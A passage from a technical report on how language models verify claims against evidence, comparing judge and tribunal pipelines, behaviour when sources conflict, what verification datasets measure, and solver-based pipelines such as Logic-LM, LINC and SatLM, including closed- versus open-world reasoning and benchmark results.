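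3. Another model call, the auditor, decides what each quotation shows, without being told which side it was meant to help.
4. Code derives a verdict from the findings that survive, or abstains if there are none.

The table splits each system's errors by kind, using the study's counts. A wrong decision is an incorrect verdict of supported, refuted or conflicting. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

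| System | Correct | Wrong decision | Wrongly "not enough information" | Failed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 186 | 50 | 60 | 4 |
| Qwen 27B judge | 156 | 28 | 113 | 3 |
| Gemma 31B judge | 157 | 38 | 103 | 2 |
| Nemotron 30B judge | 99 | 22 | 176 | 3 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 49 | 55 | 0 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 164 | 36 | 98 | 2 |

The smallest judge outperformed the larger ones. The 27B judge made far fewer wrong decisions than the 9B judge, but it did worse overall because it answered "not enough information" so often.

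One of those answers concerned a claim that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge labeled the claim supported, as the annotators had, while the 27B judge labeled it as not having enough information. The 27B judge was right under strict entailment, since the packet could describe two other people. Some of its 113 errors of this kind therefore come from a difference with the annotators over how much a reader may assume.

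The vote of five was correct on ten more claims than the single judge. That is a small improvement, given that shuffling the passages alone changed whether the answer was correct on 8% of claims.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested six versions of the Tribunal, with different models in the roles. The versions got between 153 and 164 claims right. They abstained on almost half of the claims, and the study scored each abstention as "not enough information". When they reached a verdict, it was correct 77% to 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the 9B judge and 81% for the 27B judge. Using code to derive the verdict made it traceable but hardly more accurate, because the code relied on the auditor's reading of each quotation. Versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models proposed the findings.

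The Tribunal was more useful as a second stage, where any verdict it reached replaced the 9B judge's. Together they got 195 claims right, about as many as the vote, using similar resources. The Tribunal also overturned seven of the judge's correct verdicts.

Using a model from another company did not make the errors more independent. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of those they gave the same wrong verdict.

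The researchers then removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages about other claims, so the ideal response was to decide none of the claims. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims (14%) and the 27B judge decided 21 (7%). The two versions of the Tribunal in this test decided 38 and 25.

Pavlíček and colleagues do not count all of these as errors, because a model may know the answer from its training, and because some of the replacement passages, which were chosen for their similarity to the claim, may be relevant to it. Between 63% and 81% of the decisions matched the fact-checkers' verdict, which would be surprising if the models were guessing. A correct verdict from memory would still lack support in the packet, but the labels don't show whether a model relied on memory or on a passage that happened to help.

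At least one case is a clear error. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one passage mentioned that a different statement came from a prank website called React 365. Both proposing roles quoted this as a refutation, the auditor agreed, and the code returned "refuted". The passage had nothing to do with the claim, although the quotation was genuine and the code followed its rule.

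These numbers are a poor guide to the error rates of the best commercial systems, because the models were small, compressed to run on one machine and had written reasoning switched off. The researchers had also developed the judge's prompt on the 9B model. But the annotators' answers are easier to read than web pages. In earlier runs with retrieved pages, the 9B judge got only 50 and 39 claims right in two sets of 100, while answering "refuted" every time would have got 66 and 60 right.

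### When the sources disagree

The 45 claims with conflicting evidence were the hardest for every system. The 9B judge got seven right, the 27B judge got one, and the Tribunals got none.

More capable models also tend to pick a side when evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four model judges 150 claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting, together with the annotators' evidence. The prompt defined the "conflicting" label in detail and included three worked examples and an instruction not to collapse mixed evidence into one side. The judges still answered "supported" or "refuted" on 21% of the claims for Mistral Small 4, 29% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 30% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48% for gpt-oss-120b. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels, the rates were between 59% and 64%.

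One of the claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of three older models labeled the claim "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu also tested whether the judges had missed the conflict or had detected it and chosen a side anyway. In a fresh session, Xu asked each judge to state whether the same evidence contained material on both sides, and to quote that material. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier chosen one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The other two models did too poorly on a validity check for their answers to be informative. So these two judges could usually detect the conflict when asked about it directly, much as models can often state a fact that they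 fail to use. They may still have missed it while producing the verdict.

Three of the four models judged better when they had to list the evidence on each side first, but this also caused some new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims but wrongly labelled 11 more of the clear-cut claims as conflicting.

The study's weak point is its reliance on AVeriTeC's label. In a trial, two people independently reviewed 20 claims, and they never both judged the same claim conflicting. Xu did not complete the larger review planned after the trial. The rates therefore measure how often judges disagree with the label, and some of those disagreements may be reasonable.

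Other tests require the system to pick a side. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, collected 33,686 posts on X that had attracted opposing Community Notes, the short comments that users write to correct or defend a post. Their method has GPT-4o decide whether each note supports or refutes the post and score its quality. A program adds up the scores on each side and the larger total wins, with ties going to "refuted". GPT-4o then checks whether the winning notes really establish the verdict. (Formal argumentation, which a later section covers, uses more elaborate rules on claims of this kind.)

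CoVer's accuracy is 86.0%, but a program that always answered "refuted" would score 81.5%, because that share of the posts has that label. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two labels, is only 64.5%, against 76.1% for an existing method called Confact. These figures imply that CoVer was right on about 99% of the refuted posts and only 30% of the supported ones. Its cautious rules make it reject nearly all the false posts, but also most of the true ones.

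In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues gave twelve models a text and a list of facts from a database, either of which was enough to answer the question. GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer 87.3% of the time when both sources were correct, 51.9% when the text was false, and 32.1% when the database facts were false.

The drop is large, but I don't think it shows bad reasoning in every case. If two sources contradict each other and nothing marks one as more reliable, a model can find the "right" answer only from memory or by luck. The gap between 51.9% and 32.1% is more informative. When asked to answer directly, the models tended to rely on short database entries over prose, even when the entries were wrong.

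### Tests that barely require combining

Models can score high on claim-checking datasets without being good at combining evidence, because many of the claims need only one passage. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 examples from nine datasets. They kept the roughly 24,100 explanations with correct verdicts and sorted them by type of reasoning.

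By far the most common way to check a claim was to find a passage that matches it. For example, one claim about cleaning before a medical examination appears word for word in its document. Combining information from several places was much rarer overall, although about half of the cases in one dataset of news summaries needed it. Step-by-step checking accounted for at most about 0.9% of any dataset.

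The study probably understates how much synthesis these datasets require, because it dropped the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, and these may well include many of the harder ones. A different model might also have explained the same verdicts differently. But the central point seems right, and it means a system can score well on these datasets mostly by matching text.

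Matching fails when the claim and the document are worded differently. When a document gave the boiling point of water as 212°F, a specialised checker with 7 billion parameters rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C. Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a small checker and sorted its mistakes on the same collection of datasets. Although these datasets seldom require synthesis, failure to combine information from separate sentences was a leading source of error, affecting 4.6% of all examples. Similar wording misled the checker in 5.3%.

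### What a verdict score leaves out

Most of the tests above score only the final answer, not the intermediate facts. This can hide errors, as in the *GRACE* transcripts that contained a bad step but still reached the right answer.

Pavlíček and colleagues found the same problem in a very small sample. In one of their earlier runs with retrieved web pages, the Tribunal corrected three of the judge's verdicts, but when the researchers read the reasoning, they found it faulty in two of them. They therefore treat the Tribunal's accuracy of 77% to 81% as an upper limit on the share of its verdicts that are correct and justified by its findings. Nobody has yet read the findings in the main study to see how far below that limit the actual share is.

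Checking intermediate facts takes readers who know the subject. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues had scientists assess a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. From 68 questions and answers, the team identified 20 error patterns in seven categories, including invented technical terms, fabricated citations and failures to combine several papers correctly.

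One answer described how engineers tested an array of microphones before using it, and reported that 8 of the 185 microphones needed replacing. The expert judged the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, and also marked an error in the order of events. A model developer who read the same answer noticed only that details were missing.

When ten more scientists assessed answers about their own papers, they readily spotted wrong or incomplete answers, but the list seemed to help them find subtle hallucinations and citation errors that they had overlooked. This suggests that a reader who checks each intermediate fact against a list of error types will find more errors than one who only asks whether the answer looks right. The list doesn't include error rates, so we can't tell from it how often a correct verdict relies on an invented fact.

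## How a solver takes over the combining step

In a solver pipeline, a language model rewrites the documents as formulas, and a solver, rather than the model, draws the conclusion from them. Every fact that the conclusion depends on must be in the formulas before the solver runs.

Researchers have been translating sentences into formal statements for decades. In 2023, three papers showed at about the same time that a general-purpose language model could do this after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt: *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023). Their systems differ in detail but follow the same steps.

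### From two documents to an answer

The model first chooses predicates, the properties and relations that the formulas will use. The pump question needs three: Leeds(x) for "x was made at the Leeds plant", March(x) for "x was made in March", and Recalled(x) for "x is recalled". It also needs a name for pump 7, say p7. The predicates have to match across documents. If the model wrote Leeds(x) for document A and MadeInLeeds(x) for document B, the solver would treat them as unrelated properties and could not connect the documents.

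The model then translates each source:

> Document A: ∀x (Leeds(x) ∧ March(x) → Recalled(x))
>
> Document B: Leeds(p7)

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". In both Logic-LM and SatLM, the model writes each original sentence next to its formula. Ye and colleagues found that this made the translations more faithful. It also makes them easier for a person to check.

The question becomes a statement that the solver can test, Recalled(p7).

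Now the solver runs. Document B settles that Leeds(p7) is true, which leaves four combinations of the other two facts about pump 7.

| March(p7) | Recalled(p7) | Consistent with document A? |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes |
| true | false | no |
| false | true | yes |
| false | false | yes |

Document A excludes only the second row, where a March pump from Leeds is not recalled. The third row remains possible because document A does not limit recalls to these pumps, and the manufacturer might have recalled pump 7 for another fault.

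The first test checks for entailment by adding ¬Recalled(p7) to the premises, which the fourth row allows. The second checks for contradiction by adding Recalled(p7), which the first and third rows allow. Both tests return "sat", so the answer is undetermined.

A pipeline needs both tests. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) describes one solver's job as checking whether the premises are satisfiable with the conclusion added. That test alone shows only that a recall is possible, so a program that took "sat" to mean "yes" would report pump 7 as recalled.

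If the formulas also include March(p7), only the first row remains. The first test then returns "unsat" and the second still returns "sat", so the recall is entailed.

Finally, the pipeline turns the solver's result into an answer. For a question like this one, a fixed rule can map each result to a verdict. Other results need more interpretation, as in a puzzle about the ages of vehicles, where the solver may return "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3" and the pipeline has to turn this into "the convertible is the oldest". Logic-LM uses fixed rules for simple cases and a language model for harder ones, and the language model can misstate a correct result.

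### Which errors become impossible

A solver that works as designed cannot report a conclusion that does not follow from the formulas. GPT-4 drew such a conclusion when Olausson and colleagues had it reason in ordinary language. The premises were that international students in the US have either an F1 or a J1 visa, that students with an F1 visa must apply for permission to work, and that Mike, an international student, must apply. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. A solver would find the counterexample in which Mike has a J1 visa and must also apply.

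The formulas can still contain invented or misstated facts, such as an added March(p7). Li and colleagues accordingly list symbolic reasoning as a remedy for logic-based hallucinations, but not for those caused by missing or false knowledge.

Formulas can also omit information that the documents contain. If the model did not translate document B, the solver would return "undetermined" even for a question that document B answers. A sound solver can therefore miss conclusions that the documents support.

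The three groups state this limit clearly. Pan and colleagues guarantee faithful reasoning only if the formulation of the problem is correct. Lam and colleagues make the same qualification in one passage but write in another that the approach guarantees an answer free of hallucination. That guarantee is too strong, because an answer derived from an invented premise is still a hallucination.

The guarantee also covers only the solver's answers. When Logic-LM's formulas do not run, it falls back on the language model's own chain of thought. With GPT-4 on questions from the US law school admission test, only about a third of the first-attempt formulas ran, so the model answered most of the questions. A user who wants the guarantee needs to know which answers came from the solver.

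### How Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM differ

Logic-LM matches the solver to the type of problem. It uses a rule engine for simple deductions, a theorem prover for more complex logic, a constraint solver for ordering puzzles, and an SMT solver for law school questions. If the formulas contain an error that stops the solver, an optional step shows the model the error message and asks for a corrected version. This repairs syntax errors but doesn't catch a valid formula that misstates document A, since the solver runs it without an error message.

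LINC uses only first-order logic, the notation used above for the pump. The model translates the whole problem ten times with some randomness, a theorem prover evaluates each translation, and LINC takes the most common result. It discards translations with grammatical errors rather than repairing them. If three of the ten translations contained an invented March(p7) and the other seven were correct, "uncertain" would win by seven votes to three. The vote therefore removes occasional inventions, but not one that the model makes nearly every time.

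SatLM also uses one solver for everything, and it covers arithmetic as well as logic. Ye and colleagues designed it as an alternative to systems in which the model writes an ordinary program and a computer runs it. Such a program gets the arithmetic right, but the model still has to plan the calculation. In one of their examples, six pairs of shoes and four jerseys cost $560, and a jersey costs a quarter as much as a pair of shoes. A program has to calculate the price of a pair as 560 / (6 + 4 × ¼), which means that the model has already done the algebra. SatLM's model only states the two facts:

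> 6 · shoes + 4 · jersey = 560
>
> jersey = ¼ · shoes

The solver then finds that a pair costs $80. Ye and colleagues call this kind of description declarative because it states what is true and leaves the method to the solver.

SatLM can also decline to answer when it detects that the formulas do not run, contradict each other, or allow more than one answer. In one problem, three numbers add up to 500, the first is 200, and the second is twice the third. The model defined the total but did not set it to 500, so the formulas allowed many values for the third number, which revealed that a condition was missing.

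This works well for arithmetic problems, which normally have one right answer, but less well for documents. Even a perfect translation of the pump example allows two answers, because the documents leave the matter open. LINC would return "uncertain" as its verdict, while SatLM would abstain. A system that reads documents has to accept "uncertain" as a possible verdict, so it can no longer take that result as a sign that the model left something out.

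| | Logic-LM | LINC | SatLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | four, chosen by problem type | Prover9 | Z3 |
| If the formulas do not run | optional repair, then chain of thought | drops that translation from the vote | can abstain |
| If the formulas leave the answer open | "unknown" | "uncertain" | can abstain |

### What each kind of solver can express

The simplest solvers are logic programming engines such as Pyke, which store facts and if-then rules. Pyke can work forwards, applying rules to known facts until they produce no new facts, or backwards from the question. To prove Recalled(p7) backwards, it would find the rule from document A and check its two conditions. It would find Leeds(p7) among the facts, find nothing that gives March(p7), and stop without a proof.

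Rules of this kind can't express many ordinary statements. Lam and colleagues note that Pyke cannot state that some unnamed thing exists ("a Czech person wrote a book in 1946") and has no built-in "either … or". FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems written by experts, needs such statements. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, left both Pyke and answer set programming out of their FOLIO tests because these problems are "effectively impossible to encode in standard logic programming".

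Answer set programming extends if-then rules with exceptions, choices, counts and preferences. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, give the example of a rule that a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin. Here, "not penguin" means that the program cannot derive that the bird is a penguin. The solver, usually Clingo, returns stable models. Each is roughly a set of facts that satisfies every rule and contains no unsupported facts.

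First-order provers such as Prover9 handle "every", "some", "not" and "either … or" in any combination. Prover9 looks for a contradiction by resolution, which combines statements and cancels opposites. It first rewrites document A as "x was not made at Leeds, or x was not made in March, or x is recalled". To test whether p7 is recalled, it adds ¬Recalled(p7). Combining the rewritten rule with ¬Recalled(p7) and Leeds(p7) cancels two of the rule's three parts and leaves ¬March(p7). Nothing is left to combine, so the search ends without a contradiction. If March(p7) were among the premises, it would contradict ¬March(p7) and complete the proof.

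SMT solvers such as Microsoft's Z3 accept first-order statements as well as numbers, equations and data structures. They suit requirements such as "a grade average above 3.8" or "exactly five of these nine treatments". But the language model has to declare what type of thing each symbol stands for, and the solver can take a long time on formulas that combine "for every" with complicated arithmetic.

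| Kind of solver | Document A in its notation | Usual treatment of a fact it cannot derive |
|---|---|---|
| Logic programming (Pyke) | `Leeds($x, True) && March($x, True) >>> Recalled($x, True)` | false, or unknown if the pipeline also looks for a proof of the opposite |
| Answer set programming (Clingo) | `recalled(X) :- leeds(X), march(X).` | false |
| First-order prover (Prover9) | `all x. (Leeds(x) & March(x) -> Recalled(x))` | unknown |
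| SMT solver (Z3) | `ForAll([x], Implies(And(Leeds(x), March(x)), Recalled(x)))` | unknown |

Some of these notations are easier for models to write than others. Beiser and colleagues tested seven models on two datasets and found that average accuracy ranged from 46% with Pyke to 65% with first-order logic, though the ranking of notations varied by model.

Some newer systems choose a solver for each question. *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) first sorts the text into things, concepts, rules and constraints. It then sends questions with many constraints to Z3, those with mostly rules and no numbers to Prover9, and direct questions such as "Who is X's father?" to Pyke. This makes sense for speed and expressive power. But the solvers differ in how they usually treat missing facts, so the choice of solver could change the answer unless designers set a rule for missing facts in advance,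 as they should.

### Unlisted facts: false or unknown

If a railway timetable shows no train at 3:15, a traveller can conclude that there is none. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption, under which any claim that the information does not state or imply is treated as false. Under the open-world assumption, such a claim is treated as unknown. For example, if a witness statement does not mention a red car, there may still have been one.

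The choice of assumption changes the answer about pump 7. Under the open-world assumption, whether the pump was recalled is undetermined. Under the closed-world assumption, the solver takes March(p7) to be false because it can't derive it. It can't derive Recalled(p7) either, so it answers "not recalled".

To reach that answer, a first-order prover would also need the premises that pump 7 was not made in March and that the manufacturer recalled only the March pumps from Leeds. The second is needed because document A does not rule out recalls of other pumps. Neither document supports either premise, but the closed-world assumption adds both implicitly. By this report's definition, "pump 7 is not recalled" is therefore a hallucination, even though the model translated both documents correctly and the solver made no mistake. It may also be a more dangerous error than a false recall, since the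 owner might go on using a faulty pump.

The two assumptions also differ in how new evidence can change the answer. In first-order logic, an extra premise can only rule out situations, so anything already entailed stays entailed. Logicians call such a logic monotonic. Adding March(p7) changes the answer from "undetermined" to "recalled" without withdrawing any earlier conclusion. With the closed-world assumption, the same addition reverses the answer from "not recalled" to "recalled".

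The ability to withdraw a conclusion is useful when a text gives general rules and leaves out the exceptions. Most people who are told that birds fly unless they are penguins, and that Tweety is a bird, conclude that Tweety flies. A first-order prover cannot reach that conclusion without the additional fact that Tweety is not a penguin. When Ishay and Lee replaced answer set programming with an SMT solver in their system, the system often returned "unknown" for questions like this. The Tweety rule and the pump rule each have two conditions, only one of which is settled by the stated facts. But people assume that an exception, such as being a penguin, does not apply until they hear otherwise, while a requirement, such as being made in March, has to be established.

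The type of solver does not fix either assumption. In Pyke's notation each fact carries a value, so a pipeline can look for a proof of Recalled(p7, True) and then of Recalled(p7, False), and answer "unknown" if it finds neither. In answer set programming, the language model can write a choice rule, {march(p7)}, which lets the month be March or not. Clingo then returns two stable models, one with the recall and one without. Ishay and Lee distinguish skeptical conclusions, which hold in every stable model, from credulous ones, which hold in at least one. The recall is a credulous conclusion but not a skeptical one, which matches the correct answer. However, the language model has to detect that the month is missing before it can write the choice rule.

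Language models confuse false with unknown too. In one case that Olausson and colleagues report, GPT-4 wrote that the premises contained no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then labeled the statement false when the correct label was "uncertain".

The assumption also affects how to read published scores. ProofWriter, a widely used set of artificial reasoning problems, has a closed-world version and an open-world version, which includes "unknown" as an answer. Logic-LM and LINC used the open-world version and SatLM used the closed-world one, so SatLM's ProofWriter scores come from a different task than the other two papers' scores.

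The closed-world assumption, which treats missing facts as false, can matter most when information is scarce, and relying on it then is risky. *Synergizing Logical Reasoning, Knowledge Management and Collaboration in Multi-Agent LLM System* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2025) describes a team of software agents that stores its conversations in a database and uses a solver when a search of the database returns too little. A model then translates the question for Clingo. In the paper's example, any task assigned to Alice is complete and a certain feature is a task assigned to Alice, so Clingo infers that the feature is complete. If the database had lost the record of the assignment, the usual closed-world reading would be that the feature is not complete.

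### Producing an answer or checking one

In all three designs from 2023, the solver produces the answer. A solver can also check an answer that a language model has written. Olausson and colleagues suggest in their introduction that chatbots may become more truthful if a program can verify that their answers follow from the facts they retrieved. Amazon sells a checker of this general kind, which a later section covers.

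A checker runs the same two tests on a different input, with formulas for the documents as premises and a formula for the model's answer as the statement to test. It can approve the answer if the premises entail it, reject it if they contradict it, and flag it as unsupported otherwise. If a model has written "Pump 7 is recalled", the checker flags it as unsupported.

The checker should test the model's explanation against the documents, in the same way as the final answer. Suppose the model has also written "Pump 7 was made at the Leeds plant in March". If the checker adds this sentence to the premises, it will approve the recall, because the conclusion does follow from the explanation. If it tests March(p7) against the documents instead, it will find them consistent with both March(p7) and ¬March(p7) and flag the month as unsupported. It can then report the invented fact itself, which is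 more useful than reporting only that the verdict is wrong.

The two arrangements also differ when the formulas do not run. A pipeline that relies on the solver for its answer then has no answer unless it falls back on the model. If the solver only checks the model's answer, the user still has that answer, but no assurance that it follows from the documents. Using the solver as a checker also lets the model answer in ordinary prose, but then both its claims and the documents have to be translated into formulas.

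Ishay and Lee's system reverses the roles by having the language model review the solver's output. The model writes a program for Clingo, checks the output, and revises the program until it accepts the result or reaches a limit. In their tests, this loop accounted for most of the system's improvement, and it can catch mistakes that produce no error message. But it also lets the model's own expectations influence the answer again. If the model expects pump 7 to be recalled and the solver returns a different result, the model could decide that its program must be incomplete and add March(p7).

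## Which problems a solver improves

A solver takes over only the last step, drawing the conclusion, so it should help most on problems where that step is harder than translating the text into logic. Accuracy tests mostly support this, but they provide much less evidence about hallucination because most of them check only the final answer.

### Puzzles, arithmetic and science questions

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares GPT-4o with and without a solver on several kinds of problem. The model reasoned in writing when it had no solver, and otherwise wrote a program, either in the logic programming language Prolog or in Python with a library for solving constraints or equations. If the program had a syntax error, the model could try again up to ten times.

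The logic-grid puzzles came from ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles. A 4×4 puzzle has four houses and four features, such as the owner's name, pet, drink and job. No two houses share a value for any feature, and clues like "the cat owner lives directly left of the tea drinker" leave exactly one solution. The arithmetic tests used school word problems, including a version with numbers of up to seven digits. The science questions, from the EntailmentBank dataset, are the closest to evidence aggregation because they require reasoning from known facts to a hypothesis through intermediate conclusions.

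| Task (accuracy, %) | Chain of thought | Prolog, no example | Prolog, one example | Python, no example | Python, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles, all | 28.2 | 28.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 71.7 |
| Logic-grid puzzles, hard | 8.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| Arithmetic in reverse (find a missing input) | 90.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
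| Science entailment | 81.8 | 27.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The Python constraint solver raised the average score on the puzzles from 28.2% to 71.7%, and Prolog raised the score on arithmetic with large numbers from 69.1% to 78.0%. Translating the science questions into Prolog cut accuracy from 81.8% to 27.4%.

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem needs a large search and leaves little implicit. The puzzles meet both conditions. Each feature in a 4×4 puzzle can be arranged in 24 ways, so there are 24⁴ (about 330,000) possible grids, and a 6×6 puzzle has more than 10¹⁷. A solver tries a value, follows its consequences and backs up when it hits a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o mostly applied one clue after another and seldom used trial and error. The clues also state everything the solver needs, while science text relies on things readers already know, which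 a translation can easily miss (a later section explains why).

Other evidence supports the part about search. In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, answer set programs to work through without a solver. The models were fairly good at deciding whether a program entails a statement and at checking a proposed solution, but they struggled to compute a solution themselves. Checking and computing involve the same kind of program, so trouble with reading the rules probably doesn't explain why the models did worse at computing.

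The question about pump 7 involves only one rule and one fact, so answering it takes almost no search. A large gain on grid puzzles is therefore weak evidence that there would be a large gain on questions like this one.

The conditions in He and Wang's experiment were also unequal. The best puzzle result came from a prompt containing a worked example that copied each sentence of a puzzle into a comment and wrote one line of code for it. Without an example, GPT-4o tended to write programs that did part of the reasoning instead of leaving it to the solver, and the solver scored only 28.9% with Prolog or 38.1% with Python. Adding the example accounted for 33.6 of the 43.5 percentage points gained with Python.

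The science test used only Prolog, with no example, and Prolog without an example barely helped on the puzzles. A good example might have recovered some of the 54 points lost. But the largest gain in average score from an example in the study was 33.6 points, which would still leave Prolog about 21 points behind. So the solver probably does lower scores on this kind of text, though by less than 54 points.

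These models are old, and GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, does not reason at length before answering. Its translations also got worse as puzzles grew. With Python and a worked example, it solved 75% of the 4×4 puzzles but only 12.5% of the 6×6 ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a solver still did worse, solving 10% of the 4×4 puzzles and none of the 6×6 ones.

### Newer models need a solver at larger sizes

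In April 2026, Ishay and Lee tested their system, in which a model writes and revises programs for Clingo. They tried it with five models, including four reasoning models from 2025. The table gives results for two of them.

| Task (accuracy, %) | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro with solver | o4-mini alone | o4-mini with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of the hardest ZebraLogic puzzles | 74.7 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 95.0 |
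| Custom grid puzzles, 4×4 to 12×12 | 32.3 | 97.7 | 34.0 | 76.7 |
| Unusual Sudoku variants | 10.3 | 74.7 | 15.0 | 67.0 |
| Planning with disguised names | 83.7 | 98.3 | 81.0 | 72.7 |
| Rules with exceptions (must hold in every stable model) | 88.5 | 100.0 | 67.5 | 95.8 |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 89.8 | 96.3 | 88.2 | 85.2 |

The solver's advantage on standard puzzles has shrunk. In He and Wang's test, using a solver raised GPT-4o's score on the hard puzzles by 53 points. On some of the hardest puzzles in the same collection, it raised o4-mini's score by 6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 22.

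Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the 12×12 puzzles without the solver and all of them with it, using about 25,000 tokens either way. A puzzle of this size has roughly 10¹⁰⁴ possible grids. Without a solver, the reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew to 8×8, but less on larger ones, where their accuracy collapsed.

The gains were small or absent on BoardgameQA, the last task in the table, where the text states which rule takes priority. Average accuracy across all five models fell from 84.7% to 82.4%. The fall was due to DeepSeek V3, the one model that does not reason at length; the average for the four reasoning models rose from 88.0% to 92.0%. Ishay and Lee suggest that models can learn a routine for resolving conflicts between rules, and note that the dataset appeared in 2023 and may have been in the training data.

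A solver can also make a strong model worse if the model gets only one attempt at the translation. Without revisions, o4-mini solved 39% of the hardest standard puzzles with the solver, less than half its score without it.

The type of logic matters as much as the presence of a solver. Ishay and Lee replaced Clingo with an SMT solver and gave neither version a reference guide. On the custom puzzles, the SMT version scored 72.2% and the Clingo version 56.2%. On the rules with exceptions, the Clingo version scored 92.9%, while the SMT version answered "unknown" to nearly every question and scored 35.8%, close to the roughly 33% expected from random guessing.

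In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) also found a small advantage on standard puzzles. Their solver looks for a set of options that meets every requirement exactly once, which suits puzzles where each house gets one value per feature. With this solver, a model with 24 billion parameters solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic. The best score without a solver on the public leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, by o3-mini. This comparison is rough because the two models differ and the leaderboard may lack newer ones.

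They also built 400 larger puzzles, up to 8×10. gpt-oss-20b, a model with 20 billion parameters, solved 84.75% of them with the solver and none without it. But every run without the solver reached the limit of about 30,000 tokens before giving an answer, so the zero reflects the limit as well as the model's ability.

Models were limited to 4,096 tokens on the standard puzzles. A version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length solved only 35.5% of these puzzles on its own, while the version without that training solved 70.9%. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning confuses the model, but the token limit seems a more likely cause, since the reasoning version solved none of the larger standard puzzles.

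Like SatLM on arithmetic, their system benefits from problems that have exactly one solution, an advantage that documents lack. If the solver finds none or several, the model has to correct its translation.

### The gains of 2023, repeated on newer models

Logic-LM and LINC became known for results on short written problems, where the solver has less to search through. Those results are now mainly of historical interest. With GPT-4, Pan and colleagues reported that Logic-LM raised accuracy from 75.3% to 87.6% on puzzles about the order of objects and from 35.1% to 43.0% on law school questions. On PrOntoQA, a set of simple, machine-written deductions, it lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 83.2%. Logic-LM's advantage over chain of thought was largest on the problems that needed the most steps. Olausson and colleagues reported 98.3% accuracy for GPT-4 with LINC on ProofWriter, about 26 points higher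 than with chain of thought.

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) reran both systems on five newer models, mostly small or fast versions such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This table shows the change in accuracy compared with chain of thought.

| System and dataset | 2023, GPT-4 (points) | 2026, average of five models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LINC on ProofWriter | +26 | +9.4 |
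| LINC on FOLIO | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Logic-LM on ProofWriter | +11.6 | −5.4 |
| Logic-LM on FOLIO | +8.3 | +2.2 |

The samples and prompts differ between the years, so small changes mean little. Still, the solver's advantage shrank in three of the four rows, and it never had an advantage in the fourth. LINC still helps on ProofWriter but not on FOLIO, probably because ProofWriter consists of short artificial sentences that are easy to translate, while experts wrote the FOLIO problems in more natural language.

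Results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. On ProofWriter, GPT-5 Nano scored 96.0% with chain of thought and 97.3% with LINC, so the solver added very little. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 72.9% to 97.3%.

Canoğlu and Qara's own system had similar results when it translated the whole problem. It beat chain of thought on ProofWriter (97.2% to 87.0%) and on ProverQA (71.5% to 65.0%), where each problem takes six to nine steps, but did worse on FOLIO (77.5% to 80.9%).

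A mixed design did better than either, scoring 88.4% on FOLIO and 78.8% on ProverQA. The language model first writes a list of steps, citing the premises or earlier steps that support each one, and gives a verdict. A prover then checks each step separately. A verdict of "true" or "false" stands. If the verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the premises and the steps that passed.

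This works because the models' most common error was stopping too early. Before the prover ran, they labeled 27.0% of the true statements and 30.8% of the false ones uncertain, but they seldom confused true with false. The prover corrected 326 verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong.

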